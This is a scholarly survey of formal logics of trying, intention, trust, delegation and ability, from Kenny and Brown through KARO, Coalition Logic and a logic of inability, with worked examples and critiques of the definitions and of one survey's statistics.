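Their example is raising an arm, which succeeds if the arm is neither paralysed nor tied down. Someone who tries to raise an arm held by a rope fails, but moves it a few centimetres. Someone who tries to raise a paralysed arm also fails, with no effect that anyone else could see.

Suppose an agent chooses to do α. Doing includes trying, so she also chooses to try, and by the axiom she does try. Whether she succeeds depends on Pre(α), which her choice doesn't guarantee. The two patients can therefore both intend to book the last appointment and both try, if we treat their bookings as separate actions with separate preconditions. One patient's precondition is that her call gets through first, and if it doesn't, she fails.

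The converse link also weakens. In an example that Lorini and colleagues take from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Brett promises Belton fifty dollars for trying to solve a chess problem within five minutes, whether or not he succeeds. Belton chooses to try, but he need not choose to solve the problem, because his choice may allow futures in which he fails and still collects the money. If he happens to solve it, he does so without having intended to, which Longin and Nguyen's second axiom rules out.

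An agent still can't intend to do something if she believes its preconditions fail. Someone who is sure her arm is tied can choose to try to raise it, perhaps to show a doctor, but she can't intend to raise it.

The separation does not help with the other cases. Agents know their choices, so by the axiom they also know what they are trying to do, and unnoticed foot-tapping still cannot count as an action. The axiom also rules out the patient who loses her nerve before opening her mouth. Here it follows the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, whom Lorini and colleagues quote as claiming that if someone realises that this is the instant at which he intends to act, he necessarily begins to try.

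They extend the axiom to sequences of actions that don't involve perception. A robot footballer that has chosen to turn right, advance and shoot will try all three in order, even if another player blocks it after the turn. To revise the plan halfway, it would need an act of perception, such as looking where it is going. The extended axiom plausibly describes a movement programmed in advance, but it makes the robot's commitment to a short sequence as blind as any in Rao and Georgeff's classification.

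Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic*, later defined an attempt as the choice that maximises the agent's chance of bringing about a certain effect, given her beliefs about what others are choosing at the same time. This definition no longer treats trying as primitive, but it excludes half-hearted attempts.

### Trusting a seller

The definitions of goal, capability and intention found one of their main uses in theories of trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone had argued that trusting someone is more than assigning a high probability to what he will do. It also involves beliefs about why he will do it, some of them about the person and some about his circumstances. Herzig and colleagues translate their account into four conditions. Agent i trusts agent j to do α in order to achieve φ if all four hold:

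| Condition | Formula | When a buyer trusts a seller to send a product |
|---|---|---|
| i has the goal φ | Choice_i F φ | The buyer wants to have the product |
| i believes that j is capable of α | Bel_i ¬After_{j:α} ⊥ | She believes that the seller can send it |
| i believes that α achieves φ | Bel_i After_{j:α} φ | She believes that she will have it if he sends it |
| i believes that j intends α | Bel_i Choice_j Does_{j:α} ⊤ | She believes that he intends to send it now |

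The buyer's belief about capability is needed because the seller may intend to send a product that, unknown to him, is out of stock. If we add Longin and Nguyen's first axiom, her beliefs about capability and intention imply that she believes the seller is about to send the product. This and her belief about the result imply that she expects to have it. If we use the logic of attempts instead, her belief about his intention implies only that she expects him to try. She expects him to succeed if she also believes that the preconditions hold.

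The third formula requires φ to be true immediately after the action, but a parcel takes days to arrive. In *Trust in complex actions*, Bourdon, Feuillade and colleagues therefore replace After_{j:α} φ with After_{j:α} F φ, so that the result may come later. They also extend the definition to actions that several agents carry out in turn. The buyer trusts the seller and the courier to carry out the whole sequence if she trusts the seller to hand over the parcel and believes that, once he has done so, she will trust the courier to deliver it.

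A more serious difficulty, which Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention shares, is that the formulas contain no causal link between the action and the goal. Suppose i wants the sun to be up and believes that her neighbour can make breakfast, intends to make it now and will finish just after sunrise. By these formulas, i trusts her neighbour to make breakfast in order to get the sun up. Castelfranchi and Falcone include the goal to distinguish trust from foresight: they hold that i trusts j to do α only if α is relevant to i's goals. The formulas require i to have a goal and to expect it to come true after the action, but this does not make the action relevant to the goal.

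### Trust here and now, and standing trust

A buyer who needs nothing at the moment may still trust a shop where she has bought things for years. Herzig and colleagues call this dispositional trust, in contrast to the occurrent trust defined above, which concerns an action here and now. They define it with three conditions, κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃, under which i expects j to be capable, to achieve the result and to be willing:

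- ¬Bel_i G ¬Choice_i F φ
- Bel_i G(κ₁ → ¬After_{j:α} ⊥)
- Bel_i G(κ₂ → After_{j:α} φ)
- Bel_i G(κ₃ → Choice_j Does_{j:α} ⊤)

The first line means that i doesn't rule out having φ as a goal one day. In the example, κ₁ might be that the seller is well and has an address for the buyer, even a wrong one. For κ₂, the address must be right and the postal service must not be on strike. For κ₃, the seller might have to believe that the buyer has ordered and paid for the product.

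The formula κ₃ can express different sources of the seller's willingness. If κ₃ is Bel_j Choice_i Does_{j:α} ⊤, the seller is obliging, because he is willing to act whenever he believes that the buyer wants him to. If κ₃ is that he believes he is obliged to act, he is obedient.

Standing trust becomes occurrent trust once i has the goal and believes that κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ hold. If i believes that something holds from now on, she also believes that it holds now, so she believes each of the three implications now. She also believes their antecedents, and since belief is closed under implication, she believes their consequents, which are the beliefs that occurrent trust requires.

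The definition has the unwelcome consequence that i can have standing trust even if she is sure the conditions will never be met. Suppose κ₃ is that a seller is honest, and the buyer knows he never will be. She then believes the last implication trivially, because she believes its first half will always be false. As long as the other lines hold, she has standing trust in a seller she knows to be dishonest. Herzig and colleagues point out that nothing in the definition guarantees that the conditions can hold together when i has the goal. They suggest a stronger first line, requiring i to consider it possible that she will have the goal while all three conditions hold, which rules out trust in the dishonest seller.

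Reputation has the same four-part definition, with a group in place of the truster. The beliefs involved are those that the group's members publicly accept, so a seller can have a good reputation among people who privately doubt him. *A logic of trust and reputation* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2010) gives the developed version of both definitions.

### Relying and delegating

People sometimes depend on someone they don't trust. Longin and Nguyen define reliance as a choice instead of a belief. Agent i relies on j to do α if j does α at the next moment in every future i has chosen. A car owner who has doubts about the only mechanic in town can still rely on him, because weak realism requires only that she think he might do the repair. The axioms that link choosing with doing don't apply to reliance, since they concern an agent's choice of her own actions.

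Delegation adds communication and a change in what j may do. When the owner asks the mechanic to repair her car, she relies on him and intends him to recognise both that she does and that she is giving him permission. She must have the power to give that permission, and he must be forbidden to do the repair until she gives it. When a company president sends an employee to a press meeting, the request becomes an order and creates a new obligation for the employee. Longin and Nguyen leave open whether delegation requires trust. Their condition that the task be forbidden beforehand suits the car repair, but it excludes asking a colleague to water the office plants if he was already free to do so.

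### A survey on betrayed trust

Bonnefon and Longin use a version of the four conditions to explain two emotions. They predict anger when someone betrays our trust, and gratitude when someone we distrusted does the right thing. To test these predictions, they asked 100 people online to read eight short stories. In each story, Mr Boss needs a financial report for a meeting the next morning and asks Mr Support to write it. The stories differ in whether Mr Boss believes Mr Support intends to write the report, whether he believes Mr Support is able to, and whether the report is on his desk in the morning. Participants rated how much Mr Boss would feel each of seven emotions, on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "totally".

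Bonnefon and Longin count a story as one of trust if Mr Boss believes in both the intention and the ability, and as one of distrust otherwise. The mean ratings were:

| Outcome | Anger, trust | Anger, distrust | Gratitude, trust | Gratitude, distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report is there | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| The report is missing | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A missing report produces more anger if Mr Boss had trusted Mr Support, and the interaction between trust and outcome is large (F(1, 98) = 37.5, p < .001).

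The evidence on gratitude is weaker than it appears. Bonnefon and Longin report an interaction of F(1, 98) = 3.2 with p < .01, but this F value gives p ≈ .08. The effect size they report, .03, agrees with the F value, so the mistake is probably in the p-value, which may have been meant to read p < .1. If so, the interaction is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

In a further analysis of the stories with a good outcome, gratitude depended strongly on whether Mr Boss had believed in the intention (F(1, 79) = 20.5, p < .001) but not detectably on whether he had believed in the ability. This supports the idea that people are grateful when someone turns out to be more willing than they had thought. The smaller degrees of freedom suggest that this analysis left out about a fifth of the participants, but Bonnefon and Longin do not say why.

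The survey measures what people expect Mr Boss to feel, which may differ from what people in his position feel. It also doesn't test the definitions of the operators. Respondents read in ordinary words that Mr Support has an intention or an ability, so their answers would be the same whether intention is defined as the choice of a future action, a persistent goal or a primitive attitude.

The formal results don't predict the survey's finding that participants rated Mr Boss's anger higher when he had trusted Mr Support. Bonnefon and Longin define anger so that Mr Boss is angry if he wanted the report, thought that Mr Support ought to write it, considered it possible that he would have the report if Mr Support wrote it, and now believes that it is missing. This definition omits what he believed about Mr Support's intention, as does the definition of gratitude. Their proof that betrayed trust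 implies anger therefore also works if Mr Boss had been sure that Mr Support wouldn't write it, and in the logic he is equally angry in both cases.

The capability condition adds little in this version either, because After again covers only what j is actually about to do. Mr Boss need only consider it possible that Mr Support is about to write the report. Bonnefon and Longin also use the future-directed form of intention, so Mr Boss need only believe that Mr Support intends to write the report at some time, and can trust him in this sense without expecting it by morning.

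### Later systems: from intention to attempt, and from definition to regulation

Logics that combine belief, choice, time and action are difficult to compute with. In *A minimal logic of trust*, Herzig expresses Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition of trust in a much simpler logic. For each elementary fact p and each agent i, the logic also includes the facts that i controls p and that i is trying to change p. If some agent both controls p and tries to change it, p changes at the next moment. Otherwise it stays as it is. Suppose the heating is off and the window is open, and agent 1 tries to change both but controls only the heating. At the next moment the heating is on, the window is still open, and she is still trying to close it.

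An agent is able to perform an action if she controls every fact involved. She is willing to perform it if she tries to change the facts that the action changes and leaves alone those that it must preserve. Choosing an action is therefore no longer a separate attitude. For example, believing that the seller is willing to send the product means believing that he is trying to send it.

Herzig also defines a stronger link between action and result. Agent j's action causes φ if, whatever the other agents try, φ holds whenever j is able and willing to perform the action. If we treat nature as an agent who controls the sunrise, the neighbour's breakfast no longer counts as causing daylight, because daylight doesn't follow it when nature doesn't try to make the sun rise. But the definition still fails for facts that persist on their own. If the heating is on and nobody controls it, it will stay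 on whatever anyone does, so every action of j's counts as causing it to be on.

Herzig's rules for dropping an attempt conflict in one case. Suppose agent 2 controls the window and closes it while agent 1 is also trying to close it. Agent 1 stops trying according to Herzig's definition of the next state, because the window has changed, but keeps trying according to one of his axioms, because she doesn't control the window. Under the axiom, she would now be trying to open the window again, since trying always means trying to change something, so the definition is preferable.

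The new definition of a goal also has a gap. Agent i has the goal φ if she believes that φ holds in all possible histories that match her preferences. If she believes that no possible history matches them, this condition holds trivially for every φ, so every formula is her goal, including ⊥. The consistency axiom for Choice excluded such cases, and Herzig would need a similar requirement that preferences be satisfiable. His language also cannot express a goal of believing something, so it has no counterpart to the 2004 definition of a goal.

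Herzig distinguishes distrust from mistrust, which he describes as a lack of information about the other person. In his formulas, i distrusts j if she believes that j is able but not willing to achieve φ, and she mistrusts j if she doesn't believe that j is both able and willing to achieve it. So if i has consistent beliefs and distrusts j, she also mistrusts him, however much she knows about him. To express a lack of information, the formula for mistrust would also have to require that i not believe the opposite.

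Costantini and Pitoni, in *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2026), reverse the relation between trust and intention. In the earlier definitions, trusting j includes a belief about j's intention. In their logic, a group assigns each agent one of five levels of trust, from very low to very high, and the level helps determine which intentions the agent may adopt. They leave intention itself unanalysed, except that a group intends an action if all its members do. Separate thresholds regulate what an agent may do on its own. With enough trust it may act, with too little it may not, and in between it should delegate the action. Even an agent that is able and willing to act may therefore have to leave the action to another.

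## 1975–2026: capability, from possible execution to reliable control

A buyer trusts a seller only if she believes that he is capable of sending the product. The formula for capability, ¬After_{i:α} ⊥, requires only one possible execution of α. By this definition, a dental student who has never held a drill but might fill a tooth by luck is as capable of filling it as a dentist with thirty years' practice.

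### Kenny's darts and cards

In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that ability is not a kind of possibility. On his view, as Herzig and colleagues summarise it, a person is able to do something if she usually succeeds when she tries to do it under normal conditions. Let Can_i φ mean that i is able to bring it about that φ. If Can_i φ only required φ to be true in some accessible world, and the actual world were accessible, two principles would hold:

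- φ → Can_i φ
- Can_i(φ ∨ ψ) → (Can_i φ ∨ Can_i ψ)

Kenny argues against φ → Can_i φ with the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life. The player hits it but isn't able to, since he couldn't do it again if he tried. Kenny argues against Can_i(φ ∨ ψ) → (Can_i φ ∨ Can_i ψ) with the example of someone who draws a card from a pack without seeing the faces. She is able to draw a card that is red or black, because every card is, but she is not able to draw a red card at will, or a black one.

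The card example is harder to answer than the darts example. Dropping the requirement that the actual world be accessible deals with the darts player. But the principle about "or" follows from the truth condition itself, so it holds whichever worlds are accessible. If "red or black" is true in some accessible world, then "red" is true in that world or "black" is.

Capable has both problems. Anyone who is about to do something is capable of it, so the hopeless player is capable of hitting the bullseye just before his lucky throw. "Draw a red card" and "draw a black card" each have a possible execution, so the card drawer is capable of both. Dynamic logic, the logic of programs that After comes from, has a compound action α ∪ β, which an agent executes by executing either α or β. Capable_i(α ∪ β) is equivalent to Capable_i α ∨ Capable_i β, which is the principle Kenny rejected, restated for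 actions.

The lucky player was arguably able to hit the bullseye in some sense, because he did hit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) reports Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability, which supports this view. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it. An intentional ability also requires control over the result, though philosophers disagree about how much, and at least one doubts that "able" has this further sense. Capable expresses simple ability, which may be a legitimate notion, but a buyer deciding whether to pay in advance wants to know about intentional ability.

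### Some action, every outcome

Mark Brown replied to Kenny in *On the Logic of Ability* (1988). He accepted both counterexamples but denied that they rule out a possible-worlds analysis of ability. He sorted the accessible worlds into clusters. We can think of each cluster as all the worlds that might result from one of the agent's options. The agent is able to bring about φ if there is at least one cluster in which φ is true in every world. The definition thus quantifies twice, with "some" over clusters and "every" over the worlds inside a cluster, whereas ordinary possibility uses only "some".

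The hopeless player's throw corresponds to a cluster where the dart hits the bullseye in some worlds and the wall in others, so he isn't able to hit the bullseye even on the day he does. In every world of the card drawer's cluster, she draws a red or a black card, but the card is red in some worlds and black in others. She is therefore able to draw a card that is red or black without being able to draw a red one or able to draw a black one.

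The same structure appears in STIT logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", which Herzig and colleagues survey. An agent can see to it that φ if some choice available to her makes φ true on every history it leaves open. This operator doesn't obey the principle about "or". If the card drawer's only choice is to draw, that choice guarantees "red or black" but neither colour. Herzig and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken in classifying it as an ordinary possibility operator that violates Kenny's requirements.

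"Every" is too strict for Kenny's own notion of ability, however. A champion who hits the bullseye nine times out of ten sometimes misses, so if the cluster contains everything that might result from his throw, he isn't able to hit the bullseye either. Leaving out worlds with a gust of wind or a blunt dart helps only a little, because he also misses under normal conditions. Kenny's "usually" lies between "at least once" and "always". Thirty years after Brown, Herzig and colleagues still list this sense of ability among those that nobody has satisfactorily formalised.

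### Ability and opportunity

Another way to represent reliability is to make it a primitive. Van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, in *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents* (1998), did this in a framework for artificial agents called KARO, after knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. Following Kenny, they take an ability to be a complex of physical, mental and moral capacities inside the agent. An opportunity lies outside her, and often consists in nothing more than the absence of obstacles. KARO has a separate operator for each:

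- A_i α means that i has the ability to do α.
- ⟨do_i(α)⟩ φ means that i has the opportunity to do α and that φ will result if she does.

In a KARO model, one function gives the state that results if an agent performs a basic action, or no state if she has no opportunity. Another function assigns each agent a plain yes or no for each basic action in each state, according to whether she has the ability. Neither function constrains the other. Suppose the action is filling a tooth, and that the clinic's receptionist, left alone with the patient and the drill, could do it only by a fluke:

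| Agent | Ability | Opportunity | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist at the clinic | yes | yes | yes |
| Dentist on a beach, without her instruments | yes | no | no |
| Receptionist alone with the drill | no | yes | yes |

Capable matches the column for opportunity because the two have the same truth condition. Both ⟨do_i(α)⟩ ⊤ and ¬After_{i:α} ⊥ are true if some state results from i's doing α. In ordinary English we would more readily call the dentist on the beach capable of filling a tooth than the receptionist, but the formula is true of the receptionist and false of the dentist.

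Philosophers draw a related distinction between general and specific abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player keeps her general ability to serve when she is miles from a court, but has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with a racquet and a ball. Ability in KARO resembles general ability. Specific ability also requires opportunity, and van Linder and colleagues call the combination of ability and opportunity practical possibility.

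They intend abilities to be reliable, so that an agent who has one can exercise it at every opportunity. But the formal definition specifies only whether an agent has an ability. A model may assign the hopeless darts player the ability to hit the bullseye, and no axiom relates this to how often he hits it.

Ability is also hard to separate from opportunity when actions form sequences. Van Linder and colleagues compare two definitions of the ability to do α and then β. Both require the agent to have the ability to do α. The first also requires that she have the ability to do β in every state that results from α. The second requires that α actually result in a state where she has the ability to do β. Under the first definition, the dentist on the beach has the ability to fill a tooth and then fly to the moon, because she has no opportunity to fill a tooth and so no state results from her doing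 it. Under the second, she lacks the ability to fill a tooth and then wash her hands, for the same reason. Her circumstances therefore affect an ability that was supposed to be internal to her.

### Power over a result

Longin and Nguyen get closer to reliable control without a new primitive. They define an agent's power to ensure φ by doing α as

Power_i(φ, α) = Capable_i α ∧ After_{i:α} φ.

An agent has the power to achieve φ by doing α if at least one execution of α is possible and every possible execution leads to φ. Both conditions are needed. Without the first, a patient would have the power to get a filling at a clinic that has closed down, because "after every visit to the clinic, the tooth has a filling" is trivially true when no visit is possible. In KARO, where a basic action has at most one result, ⟨do_i(α)⟩ φ already amounts to power in this sense.

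"Some execution, and φ after every execution" has the same structure as Brown's clusters, except that the action now has a name. The hopeless player is capable of throwing a dart, but he doesn't have the power to hit the bullseye by throwing, because some throws miss. The person drawing a card has the power to get a red or black card by drawing, but not the power to get a red one.

But these results depend on which actions the language names. If "hit the bullseye" is an action, the hopeless player is capable of it, and the dart is in the bullseye after every execution of it. He therefore has the power to get the dart into the bullseye by performing that action. Given the axiom that an agent does whatever she chooses and is capable of, he would hit the bullseye every time he chose to. The definition therefore works only if action symbols stand for things agents can do at will, and anything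 that depends on luck is described as a result of an action.

### How "can" turns into "will"

The linear-time logic that Bonnefon and Longin used in 2009 for their work on trust lacks even the weak notion of capability. In that logic, After_{i:α} φ means only "if i is about to do α, then φ is true at the next instant", so being capable of α is the same as being about to do it.

Bonnefon and Longin read After_{i:α} ⊥ as "α cannot be performed by i", but the formula is true of anyone who isn't about to do α. They also introduce a notation for refraining, which treats not doing α as an action of its own, and define it as ¬Does_{i:α} ⊤, which in their logic is equivalent to After_{i:α} ⊥. A patient locked in the waiting room and a patient who prefers to sit there are therefore each both incapable of leaving and refraining from it. The formula for power, Capable_i α ∧ After_{i:α} φ, likewise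 means that i is about to do α and that φ will follow, so agents have only the powers they are about to use.

The collapse has an odd effect on distrust. Bonnefon and Longin say that one reason to distrust someone is the belief that he lacks the capacity to achieve the result by his action, which they write as Bel_i ¬After_{j:α} φ. In their logic, ¬After_{j:α} φ is equivalent to "j is about to do α and φ will be false next". So if Mr Boss distrusts Mr Support because he believes Mr Support is unable to produce the financial report, Mr Boss must also believe that Mr Support is about to write the report and that it will not exist afterwards.

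As Meyer and colleagues present them, "α has a possible execution that leads to φ" and "α is about to happen and will lead to φ" have the same truth condition. Their meanings differ only because the first is evaluated in models where a world may have several successors. The second is evaluated in linear models, where a world has at most one successor, so the only possible execution is the actual one.

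Longin and Nguyen's separate relations for possible and actual action solve this problem, because they let an agent be capable of something she is not about to do. Mr Boss can now distrust Mr Support without having to believe that he will write the report.

The formula for distrust still needs a correction. ¬After_{j:α} φ is true only if α has a possible execution after which φ is false, so it implies that j is capable of α. If Mr Boss thinks that Mr Support has no way to write the report, the formula doesn't apply, although this is the plainest case of incapacity. Bel_i ¬Power_j(φ, α) covers both the doubt that j can do α and the doubt that α will lead to φ.

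Another repair keeps linear histories. *A dynamic logic of agency I*, by Herzig and Lorini, combines an operator for actual action with one for historical possibility, which means "on some history that passes through the present moment". An agent can do α if she does α on at least one such history. Since the actual history is one of them, whoever does α can do it, and the logic needs no separate condition for this. The paper then defines the powers of individuals and groups from these two operators, and adds knowledge to distinguish having a capability from having a power.

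### The thief and the combination

An example from Lorini, Herzig and colleagues, in *Grounding power on actions and mental attitudes*, shows why knowledge was added. Suppose a thief wants to open a safe whose combination is 472, but he doesn't know the combination. He is capable of dialling 472, since he is physically able to and nothing prevents him, and every execution of that action opens the safe. Power_i(open, dial 472) is therefore true, yet we would say that he can't open the safe. Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility*, uses a similar case to challenge the view that "can" always expresses compatibility with certain facts. That view works well for "hydrangeas can grow here", where the facts concern soil and climate, but less well for a person in front of a safe.

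It isn't enough for the thief to believe that he has the power to open the safe by some combination or other. He believes this already, because every such safe has a combination. What he lacks is a particular combination of which he believes that it will open the safe. With a three-digit lock, the difference is between these formulas:

- Bel_i(Power_i(open, dial 000) ∨ … ∨ Power_i(open, dial 999))
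- Bel_i Power_i(open, dial 000) ∨ … ∨ Bel_i Power_i(open, dial 999)

Only the first is true of him. KARO makes the same distinction. In it, an agent can achieve φ by a particular action α if she knows that she has the practical possibility of doing so.

Lorini and colleagues illustrate the point with two doors, one of which hides a treasure. The agent correctly believes that one of his options will get him the treasure, but he can't correctly believe of either door that opening it will. Their definition of power therefore requires that i could make a choice in which he correctly believes that he is doing α and that φ will result. He must also correctly believe that there is some way everyone could act that would leave φ false. This excludes the power to ensure that 2 + 2 = 4, and also the power to ensure the sunrise by making breakfast, which the earlier definitions of intention and trust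 allowed.

Lorini and colleagues define knowledge as true belief, so an agent can still have a power by luck. If the thief dreamt of the number 472 and is now certain that it opens the safe, his belief is true, and by this definition he has the power to open it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the concept is for. The safe's owner has good reason to treat the thief as able to open it, because he will succeed if he tries, but someone hiring a safe-breaker has no reason to rely on his dreams.

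A person can also know what to do and still be unable to do it at will. Lorini and colleagues describe an agent who can raise his arm only if a second agent doesn't block it. They hold that he lacks the "power to" raise it, because an agent with that power must be able to perform the action and must perform it whenever he intends to, no matter what the others do. This is close to the conditional analysis of ability, on which someone is able to do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. The requirement that the agent be able to perform the action is a useful addition. Suppose a patient fears needles so much that she cannot form the intention to sit still for an injection. It may be true that she would sit still if she intended to. But since doing an action requires intending it in this logic, there is no option on which she sits still, and she lacks the power.

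### Ability whatever the others do

The phrase "no matter what the others do" is central to logics of strategic ability, which come from game theory. The basic one is Coalition Logic, which the computer scientist Marc Pauly published in 2002. Its models assign an outcome to every combination of actions by all the agents. The formula ⟨C⟩ φ means that the agents in group C have a joint action that makes φ true in the outcome, whatever the other agents do at the same time. Alternating-time temporal logic extends the idea from a single step to strategies over time.

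⟨C⟩ φ has Brown's two layers, but the other agents now supply the possible outcomes. In Longin and Nguyen's logic, the two patients who phone the clinic at the same moment for the last free appointment can each have the power to get it by booking. A_{i:α} lists the possible results of one patient's booking, and no condition requires her list to be compatible with the other patient's. In Coalition Logic, the model must have an outcome for the case in which both phone, and at most one of them has the appointment in that outcome. At most one of them can therefore ensure that she gets it. More generally, if two groups with no members in common can each ensure something, then together they can ensure both things, so the results they can ensure are never incompatible.

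Under strategic ability, the thief counts as able to open the safe even if he does not know which action opens it. He has an action that opens it whatever anyone else does, so ⟨thief⟩ open is true. The notion can also be too demanding. If the model includes an electricity company that might cut off the supply, even the best dentist cannot ensure a filling, and so does not count as able to provide one.

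### A logic of inability

Most work on strategic ability asks what groups can achieve. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, turns the question round and adds an operator for what they cannot achieve:

Iab_C φ ↔ ¬⟨C⟩ φ.

A group is unable to ensure φ if, for each of its joint actions, the others have some response that leads to an outcome where φ is false. Since one can replace every occurrence of Iab_C φ with ¬⟨C⟩ φ, the operator adds nothing that Coalition Logic could not already express, and Wang proves that it yields no new theorems in the old language. The interest lies in which inferences about inability are valid. Several tempting ones fail:

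| Inference | Valid? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| If a group cannot ensure φ, no part of it can | yes | The larger group could always do what the smaller one does |
| If two agents each cannot ensure φ, together they cannot | no | A door that opens only if both turn a key |
| If C cannot ensure "φ or ψ", it cannot ensure φ | yes | Ensuring φ would ensure "φ or ψ" |
| If C cannot ensure φ and cannot ensure ψ, it cannot ensure "φ or ψ" | no | Kenny's card drawer |
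| Either C cannot ensure φ or C cannot ensure ¬φ | no | Someone who controls a light switch |
| If C cannot ensure φ, the others can ensure ¬φ | no | Matching pennies |

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 cannot ensure that the coins match, because player 2 might show the other side, and player 2 cannot ensure that they differ, because player 1 might show the same side. So a group's inability to ensure φ does not generally imply that the remaining agents can ensure ¬φ. The implication does hold when the group contains all the agents or none. If all the agents together cannot ensure φ, then φ will be false in the next state whatever they do. If the group is empty, its inability means only that φ is not bound to come true, so all the agents together can ensure ¬φ.

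Wang also defines strategic impotence, where a group can ensure neither φ nor ¬φ. The card drawer is impotent with respect to the colour of her card, but in Longin and Nguyen's logic she is capable of drawing a red card and capable of drawing a black one.

Wang claims that the axioms are complete, meaning that they yield every valid formula, but the printed list lacks an axiom needed for this. Pauly's original system includes the principle that whoever can ensure "φ and ψ" can ensure φ, which Wang's list omits and the other axioms do not imply. Suppose there are two agents and three outcomes, a, b and c. Agent 1 can ensure a, both agents together can ensure any outcome or set of outcomes, and nobody has any other ability except the trivial one of ensuring that a, b or c occurs. Every printed axiom holds, but agent 1 can ensure a without being able to ensure "a or b". The laws in the table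 still hold because Wang proves them directly from the models.

Wang acknowledges that the logic does not distinguish being unable to do something from not knowing how, so the thief does not count as unable to open the safe. Wang suggests that claims of inability could be used in AI safety to state that a system cannot ensure a harmful outcome, but warns that this does not fully guarantee safety, because the harm may still occur. The card drawer, for example, cannot ensure a red card but still draws one half the time.

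To exclude an outcome, one has to deny that it is possible, which is a much stronger claim than denying that someone can ensure it. Capable is useful here because it is weak. A dental receptionist counts as capable of filling a tooth because she could do it by luck, so Capable is a poor test of whether to let someone fill one. But if she is not capable of it, she cannot do it even by luck. A clinic that wants to keep her from drilling should therefore lock up the drill rather than rely on her lack of skill.

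## Logical omniscience and side effects in the three definitions

Capable holds of too many actions because a single lucky execution is enough to satisfy it. Goal and Intend also hold too often, because both definitions start with Choice. Choice is a normal modal operator, so an agent chooses every logical consequence of what she chooses. Under strong realism, she also chooses everything she believes will accompany what she chooses.

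These two results are easy to confuse. *Pro-attitudes*, part of a survey of theories of agency, describes the side-effect problem as the prediction that agents have the logical consequences of their goals as goals, and illustrates it with the pain of going to the dentist. But a painless visit is logically possible, so pain is not a logical consequence of going. The patient expects pain only because of what she believes about drills. If we weaken the link between belief and choice, she no longer has to choose the pain, but she still has to choose every logical consequence of what she chooses.

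### Closure under logical consequence

Suppose that φ logically implies ψ. For example, φ might be "the patient has had a cavity and the dentist has filled it", and ψ "the patient has had a cavity". The two rules for a normal operator then give:

1. φ → ψ is a logical truth.
2. Bel_i(φ → ψ), because agents believe every logical truth.
3. Bel_i φ → Bel_i ψ, because belief is closed under implication.

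Replacing Bel with Choice in the same three lines shows that Choice_i φ implies Choice_i ψ. The argument also extends to joint consequences of several sentences. If φ and χ together imply ψ, then φ → (χ → ψ) is a logical truth, and using the second rule twice takes the agent from φ and χ to ψ.

The proof for Goal has to get past F, which does not obey the second rule. But F does pass on logical consequences. If B is true whenever A is, then a history on which A is true at some time has B true at that same time. This gives two further lines:

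4. F Bel_i φ → F Bel_i ψ, because line 3 holds in every world at every time.
5. Choice_i F Bel_i φ → Choice_i F Bel_i ψ, because Choice is closed under logical consequence.

Line 5 is Goal_i φ → Goal_i ψ, so a patient whose goal is to have had a cavity and had it filled also has the goal of having had a cavity.

Longin and Nguyen also define an intention with a result. Agent i intends to do α in order to ensure φ if Choice_i Does_{i:α} φ, meaning that in every world i has chosen, i is about to do α and φ will be true afterwards. If φ logically implies ψ, then Does_{i:α} φ implies Does_{i:α} ψ, and because Choice is closed under implication, i also intends to do α in order to ensure ψ. By their reading of the formula, the patient therefore intends to go to the dentist in order to have had a cavity. She also intends to go in order to ensure that the clinic is either open or not, since φ implies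 ⊤.

An intention to perform an action with no stated result, written Intend_i α, has fewer such consequences because simple action symbols do not imply one another. The consequences reappear with the either-or action α ∪ β, where someone who intends to go to the dentist also intends to go to the dentist or burgle the clinic.

Closure is not a problem for ability. Suppose φ implies ψ. If every execution of α leads to φ, then every execution also leads to ψ, so an agent who can ensure φ by doing α can also ensure ψ by doing α. We should expect this, because what an agent can bring about does not depend on her goals.

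The problem extends beyond the Toulouse definitions. Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, found that all the recent formal accounts of intention and belief they cite, apart from their own, use normal operators.

### Why idealisation excuses belief but not intention

Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but people who know the rules don't know the answer. A logician can still defend omniscient belief as an idealisation. If φ is true, everything that follows from it is true, so an agent who also believes those consequences makes no new errors. With more time and memory, she would work out more of them. Bel describes the limit of this process, or what her beliefs commit her to.

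Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, deny that closure can be defended for intention even as an idealisation. They give two reasons why someone may intend φ without intending a consequence of it. First, he may be ignorant of the consequence. A person may intend to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine, because he has never heard of cysteine or doesn't know that it comes from animal products. Second, he may not believe he controls the consequence, and one can intend only what one believes one controls.

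Assuming that agents reason perfectly resolves the vegan example, since he will presumably intend to avoid cysteine once he learns where it comes from. But a patient who reasons perfectly still doesn't go to the dentist in order to have had a cavity. She knows that she has had one, and better reasoning gives her no reason to aim at it. A reason to pursue something need not be a reason to pursue its consequences, even though the consequences of a true sentence are true. A better reasoner foresees more consequences, so she has more unwanted intentions if the intention operator is closed under consequence.

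Lack of control explains why the patient doesn't intend the cavity, which lies in the past, better than it explains why she doesn't intend the pain, which she can avoid by staying at home. Khaitovich and Özgün want closure to hold when the agent controls both φ and ψ and ignorance doesn't prevent it. If staying at home counts as control over the pain, this restricted principle still makes her intend the pain. Requiring that she be able to have the filling with or without the pain would keep the principle from ever applying, because nobody can have φ without ψ when φ implies ψ. Khaitovich and Özgün mention accounts on which an agent controls an outcome only if her actions are central to explaining it. It isn't obvious that these exclude the pain, which she suffers because she went to the dentist.

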